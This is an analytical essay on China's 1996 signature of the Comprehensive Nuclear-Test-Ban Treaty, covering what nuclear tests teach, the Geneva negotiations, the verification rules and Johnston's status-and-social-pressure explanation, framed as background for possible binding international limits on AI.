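# Why China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, and what could bring it to accept binding limits on AI

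## Nuclear tests, test bans and China's arsenal in the early 1990s

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, in any environment, but it has still not entered into force. Governments negotiated it between 1994 and 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that works by consensus. China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, eight weeks after what it announced as its last nuclear test, at its Lop Nor site. By then it had carried out about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States and more than 700 by the Soviet Union. How much China gave up by signing depends on what a state learns from nuclear tests and what it can do without them.

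### What tests are for

A state can build a crude nuclear bomb without testing it. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945, which weighed some 8,000 pounds, had never been tested. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, a type that American scientists did test beforehand, weighed 9,000 pounds and exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT). The Scud, a common short-range missile, can carry only about 2,200 pounds. By 1951 the United States had a bomb that weighed 1,800 pounds, and much of the testing in the following decades was also meant to get more explosive force from less weight and less nuclear material.

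Tests also show whether a new kind of design works at all. In modern strategic warheads, a small fission bomb, called the primary, sets off a second stage that draws on nuclear fusion. Designers could have very little confidence in an untested two-stage weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*. A state may also test weapons it already owns to learn whether an accident that sets off a warhead's conventional explosive would also start a nuclear explosion, or whether the warhead still works after years in storage or a change of materials.

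Very little information escapes from inside an exploding nuclear device to where instruments can record it, according to *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), a technical assessment from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California. Designers could infer the yield (the energy released) and a few other gross features from a test, but rarely why the device had behaved as it did. To learn why, they used computer simulations and experiments without a nuclear explosion. The United States also rarely tested a stockpiled weapon in conditions close to those of its intended use. Miller therefore describes the certification of a warhead as an expert judgement based partly on test data. He adds that designers needed fewer tests for each new concept as their understanding grew, provided that the concept stayed reasonably close to what they had tested before.

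### What a ban leaves open, and to whom

A test ban prohibits nuclear explosions but allows most other weapons work. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) lists activities that the American government regards as lawful under the treaty, including computer modelling, laboratory fusion experiments and research on the properties of explosives and nuclear materials. The list also includes subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium in amounts too small or shapes unsuitable for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Medalia's *Nuclear Weapons* (2001), a briefing for the US Congress, counts 13 such American experiments between July 1997 and December 2000. One purpose was to find out whether ageing plutonium would degrade a weapon's performance.

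These methods can keep proven designs in service and support some changes to them, but the test record limits how far those changes can go. A simulation is only as trustworthy as its agreement with real data, and for a complete nuclear explosion those data come from past tests. Miller considers the American approach valid as long as modifications are well grounded in those tests and leave a sufficient margin against failure. The National Research Council similarly finds that, under a ban, a state can confidently deploy only designs within the range it has already tested.

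How well simulation replaces testing is still disputed. Miller was replying to the analyst Mark Schneider, who compares relying on simulation to putting aircraft into service without flight tests and suspects the laboratories of defending their own programme. Miller has better access to the evidence, but he works at one of the laboratories Schneider criticises. The disagreement matters less for China's case than it may seem. If Schneider is right, every nuclear state loses something under a ban, and if Miller is right, states with extensive test data lose little but those with less data lose more.

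Medalia takes the totals below from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The ratios follow from them.

| State | Nuclear tests | Tests for each Chinese test | Year of last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 22.9 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 15.9 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 4.7 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1.0 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1.0 | 1996 |

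China accounts for about 2 per cent of the 2,045 tests in the table and the United States for half. Counts vary somewhat with the source and the counting rule; the National Academy of Sciences, for instance, gives France 215. Chinese officials cited the disparity with the United States when many governments condemned a Chinese test in October 1993. According to Medalia, they replied that China had tested 39 times against 1,054 for the United States, a ratio of 27 to 1, and that it needed a few more tests for safety and reliability.

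The ratios are only a rough guide to what each state knew. Britain has the same total as China, but it had used the American test site for decades, and its weapons establishment works closely with the American laboratories. France used its last series of tests, in 1995 and 1996, to prepare for a ban. According to a French government paper quoted by the National Research Council, the series validated a "robust warhead" concept, meant for weapons whose performance France could no longer prove by testing. A state also probably learns less from its thousandth test than from its tenth, which suggests that the states with fewer tests had more to gain from continuing. The National Academy of Sciences likewise thought that the other nuclear states could make more relative progress with further tests than the United States could, and that China might have used them to make its warheads smaller and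 lighter.

### China's arsenal and the no-first-use pledge

China's nuclear force in the early 1990s was small, and outsiders knew its size only roughly. Johnston (1996) used an estimate of 300 strategic warheads in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* but warned that the margin of error was very high. Chinese arms control experts gave him the impression that the figure was about right, or possibly a little high. The United States and Russia each had thousands of such warheads. Only a small part of the Chinese force could reach the continental United States. The National Academy of Sciences cites reports of about 20 intercontinental missiles at fixed sites.

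On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Under this policy, the arsenal's main task is retaliation. That requires some weapons that can survive an opponent's first strike and still reach their targets, but not enough to destroy the opponent's missiles in their silos. A few missiles at fixed sites are poorly suited to surviving a first strike. Mobility and concealment can therefore matter more than numbers, and a lighter warhead makes a mobile missile easier to build.

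Some Chinese strategists thought a small retaliatory force was not enough. Johnston read military writings that circulated only inside China and found support for "limited deterrence", a posture with a wider range of nuclear options for controlling the course of a war. He found no explicit endorsement of minimum deterrence, the idea that being able to inflict some retaliation is enough. A few of the writers hinted that no first use weakened deterrence, for example against attacks with advanced conventional weapons. Johnston grants that these texts may not reflect thinking at formally classified levels. They do show that part of the Chinese military wanted an arsenal that more testing could have helped develop.

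### What the treaty requires

Article I of the CTBT, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans each party from carrying out nuclear weapon test explosions or "any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and may not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The words "any other" rule out peaceful nuclear explosions, which serve civilian purposes such as excavation and for which China had sought an exception. The negotiators did not define a nuclear explosion. The US State Department has since concluded from public statements by the five recognised nuclear powers that all parties understood the standard as zero yield, under which no test may release energy from a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

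The treaty does not limit the number of warheads or missiles, so a state may build as many as it likes using designs it trusts. It does constrain the quality of future warheads. The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Verification begins with the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of 337 planned facilities. Over 90 per cent of them are running, according to a July 2026 fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna analyses the signals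 and, within hours of a suspected explosion, sends the signatory states its location, time, depth and magnitude. Any radioactive traces may later confirm that the event was nuclear. The network detected all of North Korea's declared tests.

If the data leave doubt, parties can ask each other for clarification and then request an on-site inspection, a visit by treaty inspectors to the site of the event. States may also use national technical means, their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, as long as they respect international law and the sovereignty of others. Under the treaty, inspectors must work as unintrusively as possible, and a state may shield sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty. On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

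The treaty can enter into force only after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, an unusually strict condition. These states all took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. By July 2026, according to the CTBTO, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine Annex 2 states. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

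A state that has signed the test ban treaty must not defeat its purpose, and a test explosion would be the clearest way to do that. A state that ratifies the treaty through its own constitutional procedure becomes a party, fully bound once the treaty is in force. A testing moratorium is weaker than either signature or ratification because a government declares it alone and can lift it without breaking a treaty. China declared a moratorium from 30 July 1996 and signed the treaty in September, and its restraint from testing has rested on those two acts since then.

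### China's stance before 1993

For three decades China had treated test bans as a device of states that had already finished their most important testing. In 1963, after years of failing to agree on inspections, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for the first test ban, which covered explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water because each state could verify these with its own intelligence (Johnson, 1996, *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*). They remained free to test underground. China, still more than a year from its first explosion, denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve the three states' nuclear monopoly. It did not join, and it tested in the atmosphere until October 1980. By the time it announced in 1986 that it would hold no more atmospheric tests, it had moved its programme underground.

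China was just as hostile to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which allows nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded a device before 1967 and obliges those states to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. China was one of the states allowed to have them, but it still condemned the treaty as discriminatory. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) points out that the arms control agreements China did join, such as those on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, placed no real limit on its arsenal. China wanted the superpowers to reduce their arsenals first. In the early 1980s it offered to consider joining talks once they had cut them by half, and by 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts. China changed its position on the NPT and acceded in March 1992, but the treaty let it keep all its weapons and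 go on testing.

### Why the 1996 signature stands out

The CTBT was different because it restricted what China could do with its own weapons. Gill and Medeiros describe the decision to sign as the first time China agreed multilaterally to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. Arnett, in a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, calls China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy. The treaty limited new designs but not the number of weapons, and the most intrusive part of its verification has never operated. Even so, a government that had long dismissed such agreements accepted a limit that constrained it more than its main rivals, in a technology it considered vital to its security. China would face the same kind of decision over a binding limit on AI, meaning a legal obligation between states that restricts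 what they may train, build or deploy.

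## How China negotiated and signed, 1993 to 1996

On 5 October 1993, in the same month as the test that many governments condemned, China pledged to work with other countries to conclude a test ban treaty "no later than 1996". The other four recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing by then, at least temporarily. The pledge committed China to a date but left time for up to three more years of testing. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's research centre CISAC that takes a favourable view of China's conduct, the test ban talks were the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end.

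### A slow start

The talks opened at the Conference on Disarmament on 25 January 1994. Many non-aligned countries wanted a treaty by April 1995, when the parties to the NPT would meet to decide whether to extend it. They expected to have less influence over the nuclear powers once that decision was made. Johnson, who had campaigned for a test ban and observed the talks in Geneva, recounts in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that China, France and the United Kingdom wanted to go more slowly. In mid-1994 the chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, prepared a complete draft treaty. He gave up after France and the United Kingdom opposed the idea, as did China, with more restraint. Chinese delegates often complained of being rushed, and they made clear that by "1996" they meant no earlier than 1996.

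China became more active in the second half of that year. Johnson attributes this partly to a new ambassador, Sha Zukang, who arrived with more political authority and a stronger team of technical and legal advisers. The delegates worked from a "rolling text", a draft that collected every government's proposals and put the disputed ones in square brackets. By the end of 1995 it had 97 pages and more than 1,200 pairs of brackets. Some of the bracketed proposals came from China and had almost no support from other governments.

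### Six tests during the talks

China held six nuclear tests in the 25 months from June 1994 to July 1996, two in each calendar year. That was about twice its average rate. Between October 1964 and July 1996 it held 45 tests, or one every eight and a half months.

The comparison exaggerates the change a little, because those 25 months begin and end with a test. At its long-run average rate, China would have carried out 3.5 tests in the 30 months from the opening of the talks to the last test. The numbers are also small. If China had tested at random at that rate, about one 30-month period in seven would have contained six or more tests. So the pace alone is only moderate evidence that China was hurrying to finish a programme before the ban.

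On 11 May 1995 the parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers accepted that they should exercise "utmost restraint" until a test ban was in force. Four days later China exploded a device with a yield of 85 to 110 kilotons. Johnson reports that the Chinese military had first aimed to test during the NPT conference, and that diplomats from the other nuclear powers were said to have secured the delay. In June France announced that it would resume testing, and for the rest of the year both countries drew criticism.

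In December 1995 the UN General Assembly called, without a vote, for a test ban treaty to be finished as soon as possible in 1996, and China went along. The Assembly also adopted a resolution calling for an immediate end to testing, which Japan's ambassador later recalled in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996). China voted against that resolution, which was consistent with accepting a ban in 1996 but not an earlier halt.

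France held the sixth and last test of its series in January 1996. That left China as the only nuclear-weapon state still testing, as Australia's ambassador told the conference in June.

Observers concluded that China was stalling. Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) says China did not want a treaty before 1996 because it wished to continue testing. Johnson reported for Acronym, so this is not a second, independent judgement, but China's conduct supports it. China resisted an early draft, insisted on the latest date its pledge allowed and tested until eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. It is harder to show that any single demand was meant to cause delay, because at a conference that works by consensus, a demand no other country supports holds up the text whether or not the government making it wants delay.

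### The wording of the ban

China asked for a treaty that would prohibit "any nuclear-weapon test explosion of any form which releases nuclear energy", which for weapons tests amounted to zero yield. The other four nuclear powers wanted to continue very small nuclear explosions, which they said they needed to keep their weapons safe and reliable, but they could not agree on how small. Johnson and Acronym report the positions below, with yields in the equivalent weight of TNT.

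| State | Largest explosion it wanted to keep | Acceptance of zero yield |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | 11 August 1995 |
| United Kingdom | about 45 kilograms | 14 September 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | 14 May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | 10 August 1995 |
| China | officially none; reportedly several hundred tons if the others insisted on a threshold | by the end of March 1996, when it dropped its own wording |

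China's official demand that the treaty ban tests of any size was partly tactical. According to Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), China believed that a threshold of a few kilograms would benefit only the United States, which had the instruments to learn from such small explosions. China's demand made a low threshold harder to agree on.

The dispute ended in the summer of 1995. The American defence department was pressing for tests of up to 500 tons, while public anger over the French tests was growing. A panel of scientists advising the American government concluded that tests below one kiloton would do little for the safety of existing weapons. France and the United States accepted zero yield within two days of each other, and both endorsed an Australian text that banned "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The United Kingdom followed in September.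 Russia's president spoke in favour of zero yield that autumn, but his government did not formally confirm this position until the following May.

By the end of March 1996 China had agreed to withdraw its phrase about the release of nuclear energy. It gave up little, because the other parties now shared the understanding that the phrase had expressed. But it did not get the clear definitions, free of loopholes that might favour the more advanced powers, that it had asked for in 1994.

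### Peaceful nuclear explosions

China fought almost alone for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. Sha argued that a populous country with little energy and few minerals per head could not give up a potentially useful technology for ever, and that arms control should not hold back science. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried such explosions for mining and construction, but abandoned them because of the cost and contamination. The main objection was that a state could also learn about weapons from a civilian programme, because a device for moving earth is essentially the same as a bomb.

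To meet this objection, China proposed that only the recognised nuclear powers should carry out peaceful explosions, under strict international monitoring. India proposed an amendment to add any state that had already conducted one. India had described its own 1974 explosion as peaceful, so the amendment would have given it the same right as China. Pakistan had close relations with China but opposed any exception, because India might benefit. At the 1995 NPT conference, 41 states backed an Australian paper which noted that nobody had demonstrated any benefit from peaceful nuclear explosions.

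In February 1996 Iran suggested letting four-fifths of the treaty's parties approve an individual explosion. Several opponents of the exception were interested at first, because they thought no request would ever win such a vote. They turned against the idea when campaigners pointed out that it would give weapons laboratories a reason to keep designing devices. China then told the other nuclear powers that it would accept the Australian wording if the treaty also allowed peaceful explosions whenever all the parties agreed. The offer leaked, and non-nuclear states mobilised against it. Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the talks in their final year, left the exception out of the draft treaty he presented on 28 May.

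China gave way on 6 June. According to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996), Sha told the conference that China could accept a temporary ban if the treaty's review conferences would reconsider it. Canada, which firmly opposed the exception, then worked out a text with the Chinese delegation. Under Article VIII, a review conference must "consider the possibility of permitting" underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes if any party requests it. If the conference agrees by consensus, it starts work on an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits of such nuclear explosions". A separate amendment conference must then adopt the change with no votes against.

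Any single party can therefore block a peaceful explosion at either of two stages. Review conferences are held every ten years, and the first cannot meet until ten years after the treaty enters into force. China could describe the ban on peaceful explosions as temporary, but it had conceded almost everything.

Most delegations had assumed from the start that the exception was a bargaining chip, which China would trade for something it valued more. Johnson writes that doubts arose as China kept putting effort and prestige into it, and that by June 1996 it looked like an issue over which China might refuse to sign. Both impressions may be right, since a government that publicly defends a demand for two years may no longer be able to drop it without some compensation, even if it began as a bargaining chip. The date of the concession also fits the suspicion that China was stalling, because by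 6 June it had only two tests left to carry out.

### No first use

China also proposed a treaty article in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and not to use or threaten to use them against states that had none. China had already made both promises on its own. The other four nuclear powers opposed the article. Many non-aligned states liked the idea in principle but did not think it belonged in a test ban.

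Sha withdrew the article in the same 6 June speech, calling this another gesture of flexibility. China also gave up an article on the peaceful use of nuclear energy and another on the treaty's relation to other agreements. It had already dropped its demand that the preamble call for "thorough nuclear disarmament" in September 1995. The treaty included none of China's ideas on no first use, though the government kept raising them in its own statements.

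### The states that must ratify

China did much better on the conditions for entry into force. It wanted the treaty to take effect only after a long list of states had ratified it, including the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states outside the NPT that were able to test. One of its proposals named every member of the Conference on Disarmament and every state known to have nuclear power stations or reactors. China rejected any "waiver" that would let the treaty take effect without some of the listed states.

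Like China, Russia and the United Kingdom insisted on binding all eight states, and Pakistan and Egypt supported them. The British ambassador saw the treaty mainly as a way to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. France had come to accept a more flexible rule by 1996. The United States also preferred one, but it was focused on inspections and gave the matter little attention until late June. Sha later confirmed to Johnson that binding the three was a very important aim for China. He presented inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions as reasons to refuse the treaty, but he never did so with this aim.

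Some negotiators suspected another motive. Sha had told the conference that China would stop testing once the treaty had entered into force. If China meant this literally, a hard-to-meet condition for entry into force would have let it keep testing until every listed state had ratified.

India was already likely to hold out. In January 1996 it had asked that the treaty take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, which the nuclear powers would not accept. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not accept limits on its capability while others kept their weapons. Ramaker's first draft had listed the states that would host certain stations of the International Monitoring System. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the network. Two days later Ramaker presented the list of 44 states that became Annex 2, and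 it still included India. Ghose said in July that countries insisting on India's inclusion "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

### The last test and the moratorium

On 8 June 1996, two days after Sha's concessions, China tested again. The foreign ministry announced the same day that China would carry out one more test before September "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons" and would then begin a testing moratorium. *Letter Dated 10 June 1996 from the Head of the Delegation* (Sha, 1996) forwarded the ministry's statement to the conference. The statement described China's tests as the necessary minimum and their number as extremely limited. Several governments welcomed the promised moratorium but asked China to skip the remaining test.

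China went ahead with the test on 29 July, the day the talks resumed after a month's break. *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests* (Poole, 1996), a newspaper report from Beijing, gives the yield as about 5 kilotons. That was perhaps a twentieth of the yield of the May 1995 test. Poole suggests that China may have used the test to check instruments for later computer simulations, or to try out one component of a weapon. Either purpose would make sense for a state preparing to do without tests, and both are compatible with the official explanation, which was safety.

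The moratorium took effect the next day. Sha (1996) passed the government's statement about it to the conference in *Letter Dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*. The government said it was responding to the appeal of the many states without nuclear weapons and taking a concrete step towards nuclear disarmament. It also declared that China had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force", though it did not present this as a reason for stopping. It did not mention Japan's freeze on aid or any reward for stopping.

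Much of the statement defended the weapons programme itself. China, the government wrote, had suffered more than a century of foreign aggression and then nuclear threats, and had been left with no alternative. The statement ended with five appeals to other countries:

1. The major nuclear powers should abandon nuclear deterrence, and states with huge arsenals should cut them drastically.
2. All nuclear powers should pledge no first use and promise not to threaten states without nuclear weapons.
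3. States with nuclear weapons abroad should bring them home, and all nuclear powers should respect nuclear-weapon-free zones.
4. No country should develop space weapons or missile defences that undermine strategic stability.
5. All states should negotiate a convention to ban and destroy nuclear weapons.

The second appeal repeated what China had failed to get into the treaty. Such a public statement is good evidence of how a government wants others to understand its decision, but weaker evidence of its reasons. The moratorium did rule out the possibility, feared by some negotiators, that China would keep testing until the treaty entered into force.

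### Evidence and votes for inspections

One major dispute was still open, and China had said that it could not sign until it was resolved. States disagreed over what evidence could be used to request an on-site inspection, and how many of the Executive Council's 51 member states would have to vote for it.

For more than two years China had opposed any role for national technical means. Sha argued that only a few advanced countries had them, and that those countries would decide when and against whom to use the results. China had proposed adding satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors to the International Monitoring System so that every party would share the data, but it later withdrew the proposal.

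On 1 August, Sha announced what he called a major concession (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting*, 1996). China would accept purely technical national information as supplementary evidence in a request. China still refused to allow evidence from spies, and it objected that Ramaker's draft gave national information the same status as information from the shared network.

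China did not win that point. Under the treaty, a request may be based on data from the monitoring system, on technical information from national means, or on both. The word "technical" partly meets China's objection to espionage, and Ramaker put assurances on record about safeguards against abuse.

China had more success with the voting rule for inspections. The United States had originally wanted inspections to go ahead unless two-thirds of the council voted against them. China wanted them to go ahead only if two-thirds, or 34 members, voted in favour. Sha argued that a nuclear explosion is not silent and leaves lasting traces, so the council had time to examine the evidence first. He did not want inspectors "coming and going like international tourists". Ramaker's draft of 28 June required a simple majority, or 26 votes.

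In the same speech Sha formally proposed 30 votes, which other delegations had already suggested informally. He also offered a sliding scale: a simple majority if the request relied on the shared network alone, 30 votes if it combined both kinds of evidence, and two-thirds if it relied only on national means. According to Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), 30 mattered because China had counted the likely members of the council and concluded that a lower figure might let the United States and its allies order an inspection whatever the evidence.

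The United States gave way, although it had promised a few days earlier to support Ramaker's text "without change" and its representative had just warned that reopening the text could destroy the treaty. The final draft of 14 August and the treaty itself require "at least 30 affirmative votes" from the council's 51 members to approve an inspection. Only votes in favour count, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. A state under suspicion can avoid an inspection if 22 members do not support the request, compared with 26 under a simple majority and 18 under the two-thirds rule.

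China had already stopped testing, so it cannot have fought over the council votes to gain time for more tests. It risked the whole treaty over four of those votes, which suggests that it took the treaty seriously and expected that inspectors might one day ask to visit its territory. CISAC likewise reports that China held firm on two issues in the last stage of the talks, the abuse of inspections and the accession of every state able to test.

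### India's veto and China's signature

The concession to China angered India. Ramaker and the United States had told other states that the text was closed, then reopened it for China without acting on India's proposals on disarmament and entry into force. When Ramaker asked for consensus on the final draft, India refused. It also stopped the conference from sending the treaty to the General Assembly, even as an attachment to a report that recorded the disagreement.

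On 22 August Australia announced that it would submit the text to the General Assembly, where one state could not block a decision. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and 5 abstentions. Pakistan voted in favour but said that it would not sign until its regional situation allowed.

China thus knew before it signed that India had rejected the treaty and that the treaty could not enter into force without India. Because of this condition, which China had helped to secure, neither inspections nor full legal obligations would apply any time soon. According to CISAC, the Chinese delegation was not entirely satisfied with the text but judged it the best result the negotiations could produce. On 24 September, China became the second country to sign, after the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's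 Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

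## The explanation from status and social pressure

By the time China signed the test ban, it had dropped several demands and stopped a testing programme that its weapons scientists wanted to continue. One explanation is that its leaders cared how other governments saw them. The main proponent of this view is Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist whose earlier work examined the Chinese military's internal writings on deterrence. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) uses China's conduct between 1980 and 2000 to test whether social contact between officials in international institutions can explain why governments sometimes cooperate when this does not serve their material power.

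Johnston chose China for *Social States* partly because it is a hard case for such a theory. Ambrosetti (2010) gives the reasons in a French review of the book. China's leaders were used to thinking about foreign affairs in terms of power, their country was a likely future rival of the United States, and they had only recently begun to take part in these institutions. Arms control also directly affects national security. If approval and disapproval could move China on arms control, they could probably move other governments on less sensitive matters.

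### Mimicking, persuasion and social influence

Johnston describes three ways a group can change a new member's behaviour. In mimicking, the newcomer copies the other members because it does not yet know the rules and copying is the cautious choice. In persuasion, it comes to hold new beliefs about cause and effect, or about right and wrong. In social influence, it changes its behaviour to win approval or avoid disapproval, without changing its beliefs. Foot, another reviewer of Johnston's book, points out that many scholars had defined socialisation as adopting a group's norms as one's own. Johnston's definition also includes behaviour that follows the norms without a change of belief.

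Ambrosetti's example of mimicking is China's entry into the Conference on Disarmament around 1980. He writes that Chinese officials copied practices they saw other members using, such as routinely drafting working papers, and began to make technical arguments instead of political speeches. The Foreign Ministry built up a group of arms control experts. As negotiations became faster and more complicated, these experts gained the knowledge to take the lead in coordinating policy between ministries, often in competition with the military and the nuclear weapons community. Many officials' careers now depended on China's continued participation.

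Johnston's example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asian and Pacific states. He argues that Chinese officials who took part came to believe that states in the region could escape a pure contest for power.

He places the test ban under social influence. Mimicking had given China a capable delegation, but by 1996 its diplomats knew the rules well and no longer needed to copy anyone. Persuasion would mean that the leaders had come to believe that testing was wrong, or that relying on cooperation would make China safer, and there is little sign of either. Gill and Medeiros find that the public record describes the decision in terms of national interest and shows no shift towards a more internationalist outlook. China also kept testing during the negotiations. A government that kept its old beliefs but disliked being blamed might well behave this way.

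Foot adds that the book is about the socialisation of individuals and small groups, who then try to influence what their state does. This matters for the test ban because the diplomats who faced the criticism in Geneva could not decide anything themselves and had to convince leaders in Beijing who had never sat in the conference hall. Sha Zukang, the ambassador who led the delegation, seems to have done much of the persuading. In interviews that Gill and Medeiros conducted in Beijing in April 1997, he was described as especially active in presenting the Foreign Ministry's case to the military leadership.

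### From approval to a signature

Applied to the test ban, social influence works in four steps:

1. China's leaders value their country's standing as a responsible major power.
2. A large number of governments watch what China does, and China's leaders accept that these governments have some right to judge it.
3. The governments praise a state that joins the treaty and blame a state that refuses.
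4. Praise and blame both grow with the number of governments watching, so a treaty that nearly everyone supports exerts more pressure than an agreement among a few.

In this theory, praise is a reward and blame is a penalty even if nothing material follows. Material rewards for joining a treaty include the gains from cooperation under it and financial or technical help in complying with it, according to the international law article *status as a reward*, which cites Johnston's earlier work. For China, the gains from cooperation would include any security it gained because the ban also stopped other countries from testing.

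The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let C be the value of the military capability that China gives up by signing. Let M be everything material that it gains, including side payments, escape from sanctions and the benefits of restraining others. Let A be the value that its leaders place on the praise they receive and the blame they avoid. They sign if

A + M > C.

If status and social pressure had no influence, China would sign only when the material rewards outweighed what it gave up. Johnston argues that the material rewards fell short in 1996 and that status and social pressure made up the difference. Nobody can measure this influence directly. Scholars have to infer it, partly from the failure of material rewards to explain the decision and partly from what officials said about their reasons.

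The second step is the legitimacy of the audience. A government can dismiss criticism from outsiders, or even rally support at home by presenting it as contempt for the nation. Chu (2025) makes a related argument in *Social Cues*, that NATO influences how citizens and policymakers in liberal democracies view humanitarian wars because they belong to the same community and care about their standing in it. China did not belong to that community, and its leaders could dismiss Western governments' complaints as hypocrisy, given how often the United States had tested. They had a harder time dismissing complaints from developing countries, because China had long presented itself as one of them and had called for nuclear disarmament for decades. Gill and Medeiros write that China was "compelled to go along" and live up to its own rhetoric.

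The treaty also had the support of the other nuclear powers. China often had one group or the other on its side in a dispute, but refusing to sign would have set it apart from both.

Gill and Medeiros note that China valued its nuclear weapons as a symbol of great-power status, so concern for status could also have been a reason to keep testing. The treaty reduced this conflict because it let China keep all its weapons. China could remain a nuclear power and also join the treaty that responsible powers were expected to join. A treaty that required China to give up its weapons would have forced it to choose between its status as a nuclear power and its status as a responsible one.

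### Three premises and the evidence for them

Johnston's explanation depends on three premises: that signing reduced China's relative power, that no side payment or threat can explain why it signed, and that officials actually cited China's image when they argued for signing.

The best evidence of what China gave up by signing comes from the people whose work the ban would restrict. Gill and Medeiros describe a heated debate inside China, with the military and the nuclear weapons complex mostly on one side. These organisations did not oppose a test ban in principle, but they said that China was "not technically ready" for one. That phrase comes from a 1997 paper by Xiangli Sun, a physicist in the weapons complex. The scientists worried that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests and might also deploy missile defences, which could leave China's small force unable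 to guarantee retaliation.

Doubts about the treaty went beyond the military. In early 1996 Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said that China would not sign unconditionally and called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". The timing of the tests also suggests that the scientists felt pressed for time. More than 70 per cent of China's 45 tests took place in May, June, September or October, and China tested in July or August only during the negotiations.

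All this shows that the weapons community expected to lose something, but not how much China actually lost, since organisations that depend on a programme tend to exaggerate the harm of ending it. If China had already tested the designs it needed most, C was small and the decision needs less explaining. Johnston's argument therefore depends on a reliable estimate of what further tests would have added.

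*Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson 2012), a graduate student's review of Johnston's book, reports that Johnston looked for cases where side payments or sanctions had induced China to comply. Johnston accepts that other governments sometimes offered side payments, but he does not think they explain why China joined. In the case of the test ban, the obvious candidate for such a sanction is Japan's freeze on grant aid.

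China's nuclear trade with Iran was the subject of a real exchange, with a clear demand, offer and concession. The United States wanted the trade to stop, and in return it offered to put into effect a nuclear cooperation agreement with China that had been dormant since 1985. In October 1997, according to Gill and Medeiros, China gave confidential written assurances that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It also agreed to cancel a plant that would have supplied Iran with uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment. Even in this case, several Chinese officials said the leaders had mainly wanted better relations with Washington, and China's nuclear industry did not push hard for the cooperation agreement.

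Nobody has documented a bargain of this kind for the test ban, but the Iranian case shows why one can't be ruled out. China made some of its promises about Iran orally or in confidence, and outsiders learned of them mainly because American officials had to justify the deal to Congress. A quiet understanding with Washington over the test ban might have left fewer traces. Still, the test ban talks involved dozens of governments and leaked constantly, so a large inducement would probably have become public.

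The third premise rests mostly on interviews. According to Ambrosetti, Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore. Olson dates the interviews to 1996 to 2001 and notes that all the interviewees were anonymous. Other scholars therefore cannot check who said what, or how close each person was to the decision. Johnston acknowledges how much the secrecy around Chinese security policy hampers this kind of research.

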